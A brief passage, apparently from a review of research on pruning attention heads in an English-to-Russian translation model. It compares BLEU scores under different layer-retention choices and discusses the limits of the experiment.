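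They also tested whether it helps to keep more heads in the layers that earlier studies had called important. With 40% of the heads removed from an English-to-Russian model, keeping more heads in those layers gave a BLEU score of 29.17, while removing more heads from them gave 29.57. With 75% removed, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35. "Importance" here mostly means a head's position in the network, so the result is of little use for judging rankings based on ablating individual heads. The scores are also weak evidence about the original model because of the 30 further passes through the training data.
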